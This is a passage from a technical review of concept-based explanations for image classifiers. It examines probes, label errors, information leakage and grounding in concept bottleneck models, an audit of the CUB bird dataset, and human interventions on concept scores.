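The adjustment for rarity also makes the scores understate how well a network detects a concept. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of birds with a curved beak and 90% of birds without one, but only one bird in 200 has a curved beak, about 4% of the birds it flags will have one. A network can therefore detect a concept fairly well and still get a very low score.

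The bigger problem is that premise 2 is false when a network combines several concepts. Suppose bathrooms always contain a toilet, a shower, a bathtub, a countertop and a screen door, and other rooms contain none of them. Suppose also that a network judges each concept correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If it outputs "bathroom" whenever it detects at least three of the five, it is right 94% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any of the concepts, even though the network uses only those concepts to recognise it.

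The premise is more plausible when a class supposedly depends on a single concept. "Sculpture", at 0.7, could hardly explain by itself how the network recognizes art galleries. The argument also identifies a real weakness of surrogates fitted to human labels. Because the "sculpture" labels come from annotators, a surrogate can give sculptures a large weight even if the network can't detect them.

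### Passing the learnability test

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and their results show why it isn't sufficient. If they kept only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, the explanation of "art gallery" would lose drawings, paintings, frames and sculptures but keep binders, and the explanation of "indoor store" would keep only shanties.

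A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, lists two main difficulties: probes need carefully chosen data, and they detect correlations in the activations rather than the variables that cause the output.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can perform using correlations alone. They used an ImageNet classifier and 148 objects from Broden. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then collected photographs without horses that this probe had classified as "horse", and trained another probe with those as its "horse" examples.

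Across all concepts, the ordinary probes were right on 81% of new photographs and the mistaught probes on 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The mistaught probes therefore kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing, although they were trained without any examples of the concept. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary "sink" and "toilet" directions.

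Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. That is probably right, but the mistaught probes' training data still carried some information about horses. Their examples were selected using a probe trained on horses, and some of the mistakes may have been cows or other animals that share a horse's features. Even so, 81% accuracy on "horse" doesn't establish that a probe detects horses, let alone that the network uses the concept.

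### Random and systematic label errors

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues found, through a derivation and an experiment, that consistent label errors do more damage than random ones.

The derivation starts with a frozen network and a linear layer that turns its activations $a$ into concept scores $\hat{c}$. The layer learns from labels $\tilde{c}$, which may differ from the correct labels $c$. With the standard loss functions, each image pushes the layer's weights in proportion to the mismatch times the activations, $(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,a^\top$. When training has converged, these pushes cancel out on average:

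$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,a^\top\big] = 0$$

The next step is to ask whether the correct labels would push the trained weights anywhere else. The average push from the correct labels is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - c)\,a^\top\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,a^\top\big]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c)\,a^\top\big]$$

Only the last term remains, and it contains the label errors and the activations but not the trained scores. If it is zero, further training on the correct labels would not change the weights, so the layer is as good as one trained on correct labels. This happens if the labels contain no errors, or if the errors are unrelated to the activations. The argument assumes a linear layer, a matching loss function, no penalty on large weights and training that reaches the optimum.

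Suppose a labeller ticks "boat" whenever there is water. The errors then occur where water-related activations are high, so the last term is positive for those activations. The layer learns to give water a high "boat" score, and more labels of the same kind will not correct this error.

The researchers tested this on computer-generated images of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The task had 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They trained projections on different labels and ran two label predictors on the resulting scores. The first was trained on those scores, and the second used the true rule linking shapes, colours and textures to classes, so the second could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

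| Labels used to train the projection | Concept values correct | Trained label predictor | True concept rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, but on images that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

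CLIP and DINOv3 supplied labels by comparing images with text descriptions. Grounding DINO is a vision-language detector that looks for objects described in words.

With a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the projection still got 98% of concept values right. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to random errors averaging out, but their condition does not quite explain it. A random flip can only turn a 1 into a 0 where the concept is present, and a 0 into a 1 where it is absent. The errors are therefore related to any activation that tracks the concept. With 25% flips, the best possible score is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. These scores are wrong as probabilities, but they fall on the correct side of 0.5, which is all that accuracy requires. (The researchers measured practically no correlation between random flips and single activations, so the effect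 may be small when no single activation tracks a concept closely.)

The Grounding DINO result shows that a trained label predictor can be accurate even when the concept scores are poor. The predictor was right 100% of the time, while the true rule applied to the same scores was right 4% of the time, close to guessing. The 85% concept accuracy is misleading too, because most concepts are absent from any one image. If the classes combined three shapes, three colours and four textures, for example, someone who marked all ten concepts absent would get 70% of the values right without identifying any object. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural images, struggled to detect these geometric shapes.

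Their proposed warning sign, the average correlation between label errors and activations, did not predict this failure. Ranking label sources by this correlation, as they suggest, would favour Grounding DINO, which had the lowest value (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but did worst by far under the true rule. The derivation identifies when label errors do harm, but an average correlation is evidently too crude to measure how much harm they do.

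The researchers also tested their argument about random projections. On several datasets, including the bird photographs, they replaced the concept scores with random combinations of activations and trained only the label predictor. As they added more random scores, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random scores.

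### Applying the result to human annotators

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random label flips and labels from vision-language models, but not human mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that their result extends to human annotators, because the derivation depends only on the errors and the activations, not on who made the labels. If annotators habitually tick "bed" in any room with a lamp and curtains, a projection trained on their labels should learn to respond partly to lamps and curtains. Giving a whole species the same labels, as the bird dataset does, could have a similar effect, because both the label errors and the network's activations correlate with species.

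Such errors are harder to measure when people supply the labels. The correct labels for the computer-generated images were known exactly, but the reference labels for photographs are themselves human judgements, so a mistake that all annotators share counts as correct. Asking more people from the same group would reduce random errors but leave the shared mistake.

The result also applies only where labels are the target of training, as in a projection. In a surrogate like the "bedroom" one, the labels are inputs, and random errors in them distort the weights. In the restaurant-review example, random errors in a tenth of the food labels were enough to give food and service equal weight, although the model used only the sentence about food. Careless annotation may therefore do much more damage to a surrogate than to a projection.

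One response to unreliable labels is to discard the doubtful ones. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that builders of bottleneck models usually treat machine-made concept labels as certain. They keep a Grounding DINO label only if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the remaining labels meet, on average, chosen targets for how well the concepts fit the image's class, how fully they cover it and how much they overlap. None of these targets directly measures whether a concept is in the picture. If a detector confidently labelled a boat in every harbour image, its false labels could be kept, and so could those of a confident human annotator who made the same mistake.

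### Concepts that nobody labelled

Even perfect labels cover only the concepts someone chose to list. If the model relies on something not on the list, a surrogate has to leave it out or give its weight to listed concepts that tend to occur with it.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a model whose concepts came from its own activations, not from human labels. A sparse autoencoder inside the network finds the concepts. The rest of the network receives only those concepts, so they are part of the computation, unlike the labels in a surrogate. The architecture also allows each class score to be split exactly into contributions from the concepts. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score.

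When the researchers compared the model's concepts with an existing dataset of human-labelled object parts, they found some that the annotators had not marked, including a ship's mast, grass and a helmet. Other concepts divided objects differently from the annotators, such as the blaze on a dog's face and the windows of a minivan, neither of which matched a labelled part. A method that scores concepts by their overlap with the part labels would count all of these as failures, even though each responded to the same thing across many images. The paper shows through examples that annotations miss concepts a model uses, but it doesn't measure how many.

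A longer list could easily fill these gaps, because "mast" and "helmet" are ordinary words. Other concepts are harder to name. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that their model had classified as volleyball, and found a concept they describe as limbs. When they used an automatic method to match the concept to common English words, the best of its top three suggestions was "flexible". They also found a small set of concepts in an earlier layer that contributed to every decision. Removing these concepts sharply reduced the model's accuracy, but an annotator asked to tick what is present in a photograph would have no obvious way to record something that is active in every photograph.

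Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Length and variety are already human concepts, so the demonstration supports only the proposal to teach human concepts to machines. Explaining a model to people requires teaching them machine concepts, and anyone attempting this would have to show that annotators can learn such a concept from examples and then judge reliably whether it is present.

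## Whether a model trained on concept labels detects what annotators detect

A bottleneck model's concept scores are part of its computation, so nobody has to fit an explanation afterwards. But its "curved beak" score may not mean what an annotator means by "curved beak", because training only pushes the score to match the labels, and the model can use any evidence that predicts them.

A concept-based explanation can fail in two ways. The label predictor may use information that the named concepts do not express, which either bypasses the concept scores or is hidden in them. The scores may also rest on the wrong evidence, as when a model recognises a curlew by its plumage and raises the "curved beak" score because curlews have curved beaks. A score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would use to judge the concept.

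### Leakage through soft scores

Leakage is easiest to see with a concept that should be useless. Suppose two invented species, A and B, are equally common and always have curved beaks, so the correct value of "curved beak" is 1 for every bird and carries no information about the species. A model with soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, can still use the concept to tell the species apart. In the table, a positive species score means A and a negative one means B.

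| Species | Correct label | Concept score | Rounded | Species score, 100 × (concept score − 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | +5 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −5 |

Both concept scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. Species accuracy is also 100%, although the explanation for both birds is "curved beak". If the label predictor received the rounded scores, it would always output A and be right half the time.

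Joint training, which minimises the concept error and the species error together, favours this arrangement. Error is usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Concept scores of exactly 1 for all birds have a concept error of 0, but they leave each of the two species with a probability of 0.5, which gives a species error of 0.693. The leaky scores have an average concept error of 0.107 and a species error of 0.007, for a total of 0.114.

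Training the two parts one after the other does not prevent leakage. If beaks are harder to see in photographs of B, the concept predictor may justifiably be less confident about them, and a label predictor trained afterwards can use that difference in confidence. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage in jointly trained models. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it in models trained in sequence. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows on toy datasets that uninformative concepts can support high accuracy, as in the example above. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed hard concept models, whose label predictor receives only yes-or-no values.

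Later researchers defined leakage with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, built separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage about other concepts. If $C_j$ is the correct value of concept $j$, $\hat{C}_j$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class, the two kinds are

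$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y) \quad \text{(task leakage)}, \qquad I(\hat{C}_j; C_i) > I(C_j; C_i) \quad \text{(inter-concept leakage)}$$

In the two-species example, the correct label gives 0 bits of information about the species, but the soft score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify it.

Some designs allow much more leakage. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept as a list of numbers but shows the user only a single score for it. With 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112 scores.

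### How CUB got its concept labels

Much of the evidence about concept bottleneck models comes from the CUB dataset of bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* counts 123 papers since 2020 that developed such models, 72 of which used CUB. It also describes the dataset's concept labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

Each photograph was labelled by one crowdworker, who went through 312 attributes and rated their certainty in each label from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). After the majority vote within each species, Koh and colleagues dropped attributes present in too few species, which left 112 concepts.

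Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). At the 82% agreement mentioned earlier, the species label and the worker's label differ on about 20 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. Keeping only the labels that workers were certain of, about 55% of the total, raises agreement only to 84%.

The mismatch has three causes. A leg may be out of sight in a photograph whose species label still includes the leg's colour. The vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Finally, workers make mistakes, like the one who marked features of the body and tail in a photograph that shows only a head. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present that the species label lists as absent. Hidden body parts produce the opposite pattern, so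 they can account for at most about a third of the disagreements.

### Why high concept accuracy is a warning sign

If the workers' labels are right, a perfect observer who reported only what each photograph shows would match the species labels about 82% of the time. The bottleneck models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy so far above 82% is possible only if a model predicts what is typical of the species, including features that are not visible. A model that recognised every species could reach 100% by looking up each species' labels in a table, without using evidence from the beak.

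The 82% is an approximate ceiling, because some disagreements are worker errors. A perfect observer could reach 95% only if nearly three quarters of the disagreements were such errors. That seems unlikely because agreement improves little when workers are certain, although careless workers can be certain too.

Another comparison from the audit is consistent with this suspicion. Models trained on species labels matched the workers' labels for individual photographs 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as the species labels themselves did. But models trained directly on the workers' labels matched them only 80% of the time, so noise in those labels may prevent any model from doing much better.

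The concept labels also contain too little information to explain the models' species accuracy. When the researchers trained classifiers on the workers' labels alone, without the pictures, the best of them identified the species 37.5% of the time. The bottleneck models exceeded 70%. (The species labels would be useless for this test, since each species has its own list and a classifier could simply memorise the 200 lists.)

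Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a limit. A picture shows how curved a beak is, but a label records only yes or no, so a model could legitimately extract more information about beaks than the labels contain. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. Still, the gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation. The output may bypass the concept scores, or the scores may carry information about the species that does not come from the named concepts.

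### Predictions that bypass the scores

To test for a bypass, the researchers fitted a linear classifier for each trained model to predict the species from the model's concept scores. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy. If the scores contain everything the model uses, and the classifier is good enough, the gap should be near zero. They then repeated the fit with the scores rounded to yes or no.

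| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept embedding model | species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 points |
| Concept embedding model | per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 points |
| Concept bottleneck model | species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 points |
| Concept bottleneck model | per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 points |

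The concept embedding models' internal vectors contained the information missing from the scores. A linear classifier fitted to those vectors reached 75.0% accuracy with species labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the models' own accuracy. Linearity was therefore probably not what limited the classifier fitted to the scores. A user who saw all 112 scores would still be missing some of the information behind the model's output.

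The ordinary bottleneck model predicts only from its concept scores, so its small gaps presumably come from differences in how the two classifiers learned. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

With per-image labels, rounding the embedding model's scores lowers accuracy by 13 points to 38.8%, about what the workers' labels support. With species labels, rounding lowers accuracy by almost nothing, because yes-or-no values that match the species labels already identify the species. Havasi and colleagues' hard concept models therefore block leakage through decimals but cannot stop the yes-or-no values themselves from revealing the species.

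### Scores that rest on other evidence

The rest of the audit investigated how species information gets into the scores. Bottleneck models usually compute every concept from features that cover most or all of the picture, so a "curved beak" score can depend on the wings or the background. Saralajew and colleagues limited this by using networks whose features each depend on one small square patch of the picture. They trained the networks on species-level concept labels alone, then fitted a linear species classifier to their scores.

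| Area each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch can hold a beak but not a whole bird. Restricting features to such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by only about 5. Much of the species information in the unrestricted network's scores therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that a concept names. The comparison is imperfect because the local networks differ from the unrestricted one in other ways, and small patches can miss real evidence such as the shape of a wing.

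The researchers point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the 43% comes from a network trained on species labels. A network of the same design trained on per-image labels, which is the fairer comparison, supported only 25%.

Adding joint training to the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The two-species example shows the same trade-off, but with a much smaller loss of concept accuracy.

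The size of the scores may also carry some species information. A standard concept score is the product of the length of the picture's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the picture fits the concept. In one bottleneck model, fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The researchers infer that the lengths carried information about the species. However, fixing the lengths also narrows the range of the scores, which could make the label predictor harder to train, so some of the drop may not be due to lost information.

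### The head as a stand-in for other parts

The 33-pixel network still matched the species labels 90.4% of the time, well above 82%, so restricting its features had not stopped it from using cues to the species. Each of its scores comes from a single patch, so the researchers could identify the patch. CUB marks the position of each body part, and they counted a hit if the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept.

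| Part named in the concept | Hits, trained on species labels | Hits, trained on per-image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all photographs of a species shared the same concept labels, the model's scores for the body, wings and tail came mostly from the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive, so a patch of it predicts "yellow wing" about as well as it predicts anything else about the species. Labelling each photograph separately weakened this shortcut but did not remove it. Two birds of the same species could then have different labels, but the patches for tails and legs were still nearly always in the wrong place.

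A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow belly, and measured how often the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. The network scored 51.9% with species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, compared with 50% for chance.

For "curved beak", the high rate of hits on the head is weaker evidence than it seems. The head contains the beak, but this network also used the head to identify the species, so a hit there cannot show whether the beak or the evidence about the species raised the score.

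### Blurring the relevant part

Blurring part of the picture tests the same thing without requiring local features. If a "curved beak" score is grounded, blurring the beak should lower it more than blurring something else would. The researchers applied this test to the 33-pixel network and to a concept embedding model, both trained on species labels. The last two rows are calculated from the differences they report.

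| Blurred area | Drop in score, 33-pixel network | Drop in score, concept embedding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The part named in the concept | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The two columns are on different scales, since the local network's scores run from −1 to 1 and the embedding model's from 0 to 1. Within the second column, though, blurring the relevant part had almost the same effect on the scores as blurring an unrelated one. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and comparing the scores before and after would show almost no reason for the change.

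The scale may partly explain the small drops. Scores between 0 and 1 change slowly near either end, so the evidence for a concept can weaken considerably while its score falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This would make the drops small everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the relevant part mattered hardly more than an unrelated one. The result also fits earlier work by Raman and colleagues, cited in the audit. They found that masking part of a bird changed an embedding model's concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the part was relevant.

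In the local network, blurring the head lowered scores by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. Blurring other parts lowered scores by 0.135 and changed the prediction in 13.9% of cases. The network's scores respond to local evidence, but often to the head instead of the part named in the concept.

In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026), masking the relevant regions of a hummingbird image raised the scores of several affected concepts. Two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, but the model still named the right species.

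The audit covers only the CUB dataset and warns against treating its numbers as general estimates of leakage. The head shortcut in particular depends on every image of a class having the same labels, so it may not occur in datasets that label each image separately. For CUB, however, there is strong evidence that a score's accuracy does not establish that it detects what annotators detect.

### The case for leakage

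*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list for animals lacks "scales", for example, a model restricted to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, a model then needs some way to use information that the concepts leave out.

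An experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts accompanies the argument. A bottleneck model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model, whose label predictor also received 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3%. The two models scored concepts about equally well. The first ranked a bird with a concept above a bird without it 93.9% of the time, and the hybrid did so 93.7% of the time.

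The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two separately trained copies of the low-leakage model. The hybrid was trained with an extra term that penalises species errors made when all concept values are correct, and without this term the average overlap was only 2.01.

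Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra numbers supply the class information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the representation. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that these conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps.

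The case for leakage is convincing about accuracy but weaker about explanations, because a list of the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of the small ones. Suppose five concepts each add 2 to a species score and 500 unnamed numbers each add 0.1. The concepts contribute 10 and the unnamed numbers 50, so an explanation that names the right five concepts accounts for only a sixth of the score.

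Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. That seems wrong if the explanation is meant to be faithful to the model. Without leakage, the concept values completely determine the model's output, even when they don't explain the true species and the model predicts the wrong one.

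The defence also does not address grounding. A model can get a high ranking score for "curved beak" by using evidence from the plumage. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be useful, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Remedies that remove extra information

Some remedies penalise a model for storing more than the concept in a concept's representation. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe that ordinary training requires each representation to contain its concept, but not to contain only that concept. They add a penalty that pulls the representation towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the two-species example, this would push the scores for A and B towards the same value.

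They measured leakage by withholding some attributes from training and calculating how much the representation reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what can be learned from the concepts. They did this for an ordinary bottleneck model and for their own model with the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
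| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all measurable leakage but also most of the accuracy, because the remaining concepts contain little information about the task. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a defect, since the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. That is right if the purpose is explanation, but few people would use a model that is wrong 70% of the time.

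On CUB the change in leakage was about as large as the variation between training runs. The 96% concept accuracy suggests that these models, too, learned from species labels. If so, the penalty pulls each representation towards the value for the species, which may be the problem the audit identifies.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead limit the total information about the picture that the concept layer retains. They report less leakage and higher accuracy. For a jointly trained bottleneck model with soft scores, species accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. The limit may simply reduce overfitting. We can't conclude from these accuracies that the scores became better grounded, because evidence about the species would raise both.

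For models that combine images and text, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage directly. Measured task leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, and concept error fell from 0.220 to 0.107. Leakage between concepts also fell, though the penalty did not target it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of smaller decisions, so far more meaningless concepts are needed to reach the same accuracy.

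### Remedies that tie scores to visible evidence

Other remedies address grounding. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce a map for each concept showing where in the picture the evidence lies, and uses the maps to compute the concept scores. On CUB, its concept accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 69.4% and 59.2% for two earlier designs, and its species accuracy was also slightly higher.

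The new model's maps had mixed results when compared with human outlines on RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs with 18 attributes. About 45% of the highlighted area fell inside the correct outline, compared with 39% for the better of the earlier designs. On the standard measure, which also counts the parts of the outline that the map misses, the new model did slightly worse (16.2% against 17.1%). The model's concept scores still draw on a summary of the whole picture, so the maps do not rule out the use of evidence from outside the highlighted area.

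Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, describe a model that lets users inspect the evidence for its concept predictions. The model matches each part of a picture to the most similar of a limited set of stored examples, called prototypes, and uses that prototype's concept values. A user can look through the prototypes and judge whether those labelled "brown hair" show brown hair. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no concept values, so extra information can't leak through the decimals of a concept score.

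In a test on handwritten digits, some deliberately mislabelled, inspecting the prototypes and correcting the labels of bad ones raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. On CUB, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model (63.4% against 63.6%), but Colamonaco and colleagues treated each whole photograph as one part. A user who finds a picture of an entire curlew stored under "curved beak" can confirm that the beak is curved, but cannot tell whether new birds match the picture because of their beaks or their plumage.

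Huang and colleagues encourage the network's internal features to form groups that each support the same concept. In a single training run on CUB, their score for how well the features are organised rose from 0.500 to 0.617, with almost no change in concept accuracy. They caution that well-organised features are not necessarily grounded in the right part of the picture.

In the audit, changing the labels improved grounding more than the new architectures appear to in these results, at least for the body and wings. Training the 33-pixel network on per-image labels more than doubled the share of body concepts it located correctly. But its concept accuracy was only 74.8%, measured against labels that contain the workers' own mistakes. CUB has only one worker's judgement for each photograph, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches are the network's errors and how many are the worker's.

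## Replacing a model's concept score with a person's judgement

A concept bottleneck model may compute its "curved beak" score from a bird's plumage. A person who can see that the beak is curved may want to correct the model, and can intervene by replacing the score with their own judgement.

### What changes and what stays the same

When the person overrules only the model's value for "bed" on the daybed photograph, the concept predictor does not run again, so the values for "sofa" and "window" stay the same. The label predictor then runs on the edited list.

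| | Bed | Sofa | Window | Bedroom score | Living room score | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | living room |
| After | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | bedroom |

The model's interface would now show "bedroom, because there is a bed". This explains the new output faithfully by the test of internal reliance, since setting "bed" back to 0 changes the output back to "living room". It does not explain the original output, which the model computed from a list without a bed. If the edited values overwrite the original ones, anyone who later checks why the model output "living room" will find a record that it detected a bed. A system that allows interventions therefore has to keep both lists and both outputs.

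Comparing the two rows does help explain the original decision. If the model's value for "bed" had been 1 and its other values had stayed the same, it would have output "bedroom", so its failure to detect the bed was decisive. Koh and colleagues call such statements counterfactual explanations. They stress that an intervention changes a value in the model, not the thing the value represents. Swelling can help predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting a model's value for swelling may improve its arthritis grading, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

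### The first corrections were automatic

Koh and colleagues began the systematic study of interventions in 2020. They imagined experts correcting a model's mistakes, but in their experiments a program, not an expert, replaced the model's concept values with the reference labels.

On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most of the substituted labels came from a single radiologist, so the researchers took this as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but said that showing this would require studies with people.

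On the bird photographs, the program corrected related concepts together, so one correction set all the wing-colour concepts. It took the values from the majority labels for the species, but skipped parts that the dataset marked as not visible. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the experiment assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. The second assumption is more serious, because a species-level label contains information about the correct answer that a person looking at one photograph might not have.

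Later work, including *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for more efficient and reliable ways to intervene. But even with a better procedure, the label predictor may not be able to use a person's judgements.

### When a correct judgement is the wrong input

In two of Koh and colleagues' three training schemes, the label predictor learns from the model's own concept scores, so it learns what those scores indicate in practice, whatever the concepts are called. If a high "curved beak" score meant that the bird was probably a curlew, the label predictor learned to treat it as evidence of a curlew. A person who enters a value for "curved beak" is describing the beak, but the label predictor uses the value as if it described the species. A correct judgement can therefore make the output worse.

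The two invented species from the previous section show how a correct judgement can make the model's output wrong. All the birds have curved beaks, but the model tells the species apart by giving species A a "curved beak" score of 0.95 and species B a score of 0.85. Suppose a person looks at a photograph of a species B bird, correctly sees a curved beak and sets the score to 1. The species score, 100 × (concept score − 0.9), goes from −5 to +10, and the output changes from B to A. If the person did this for every photograph, all their judgements would be correct, but the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

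In this example, the person's judgement was the same as the model's rounded score. This suggests testing whether accuracy changes when a model's scores are replaced with their rounded values. *Measuring What Matters* reports this test for its robot task. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots with at least one replaced score.

| Source of the concepts and labels used in training | Model's own rounded answers | Correct answers |
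| --- | --- | --- |
| The true rule for classifying robots | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concepts that annotators would probably list, labelled correctly | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

In the last three rows, replacing the scores with correct answers did at least as much damage as replacing them with the model's own answers, so the damage came from losing the original scores rather than from wrong values. The paper convincingly attributes this to leakage, though some of the damage may come from the numbers used for "yes" and "no", which were the 95th and 5th percentiles of the training scores.

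In the first two rows, the label predictor had learned from correct concept values, and correct answers helped a great deal. The exact zeros suggest that the predictor was already receiving yes-or-no values, which rounding could not change.

The contrast was similar on real photographs. On a dataset of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a model trained on clinicians' concept labels. For a model with automatic labels, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all of them left it slightly below where it started. On 25 bird species, correcting all 312 attributes raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for one with automatic labels. The bird figures come from a single training run.

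### When the argument fails

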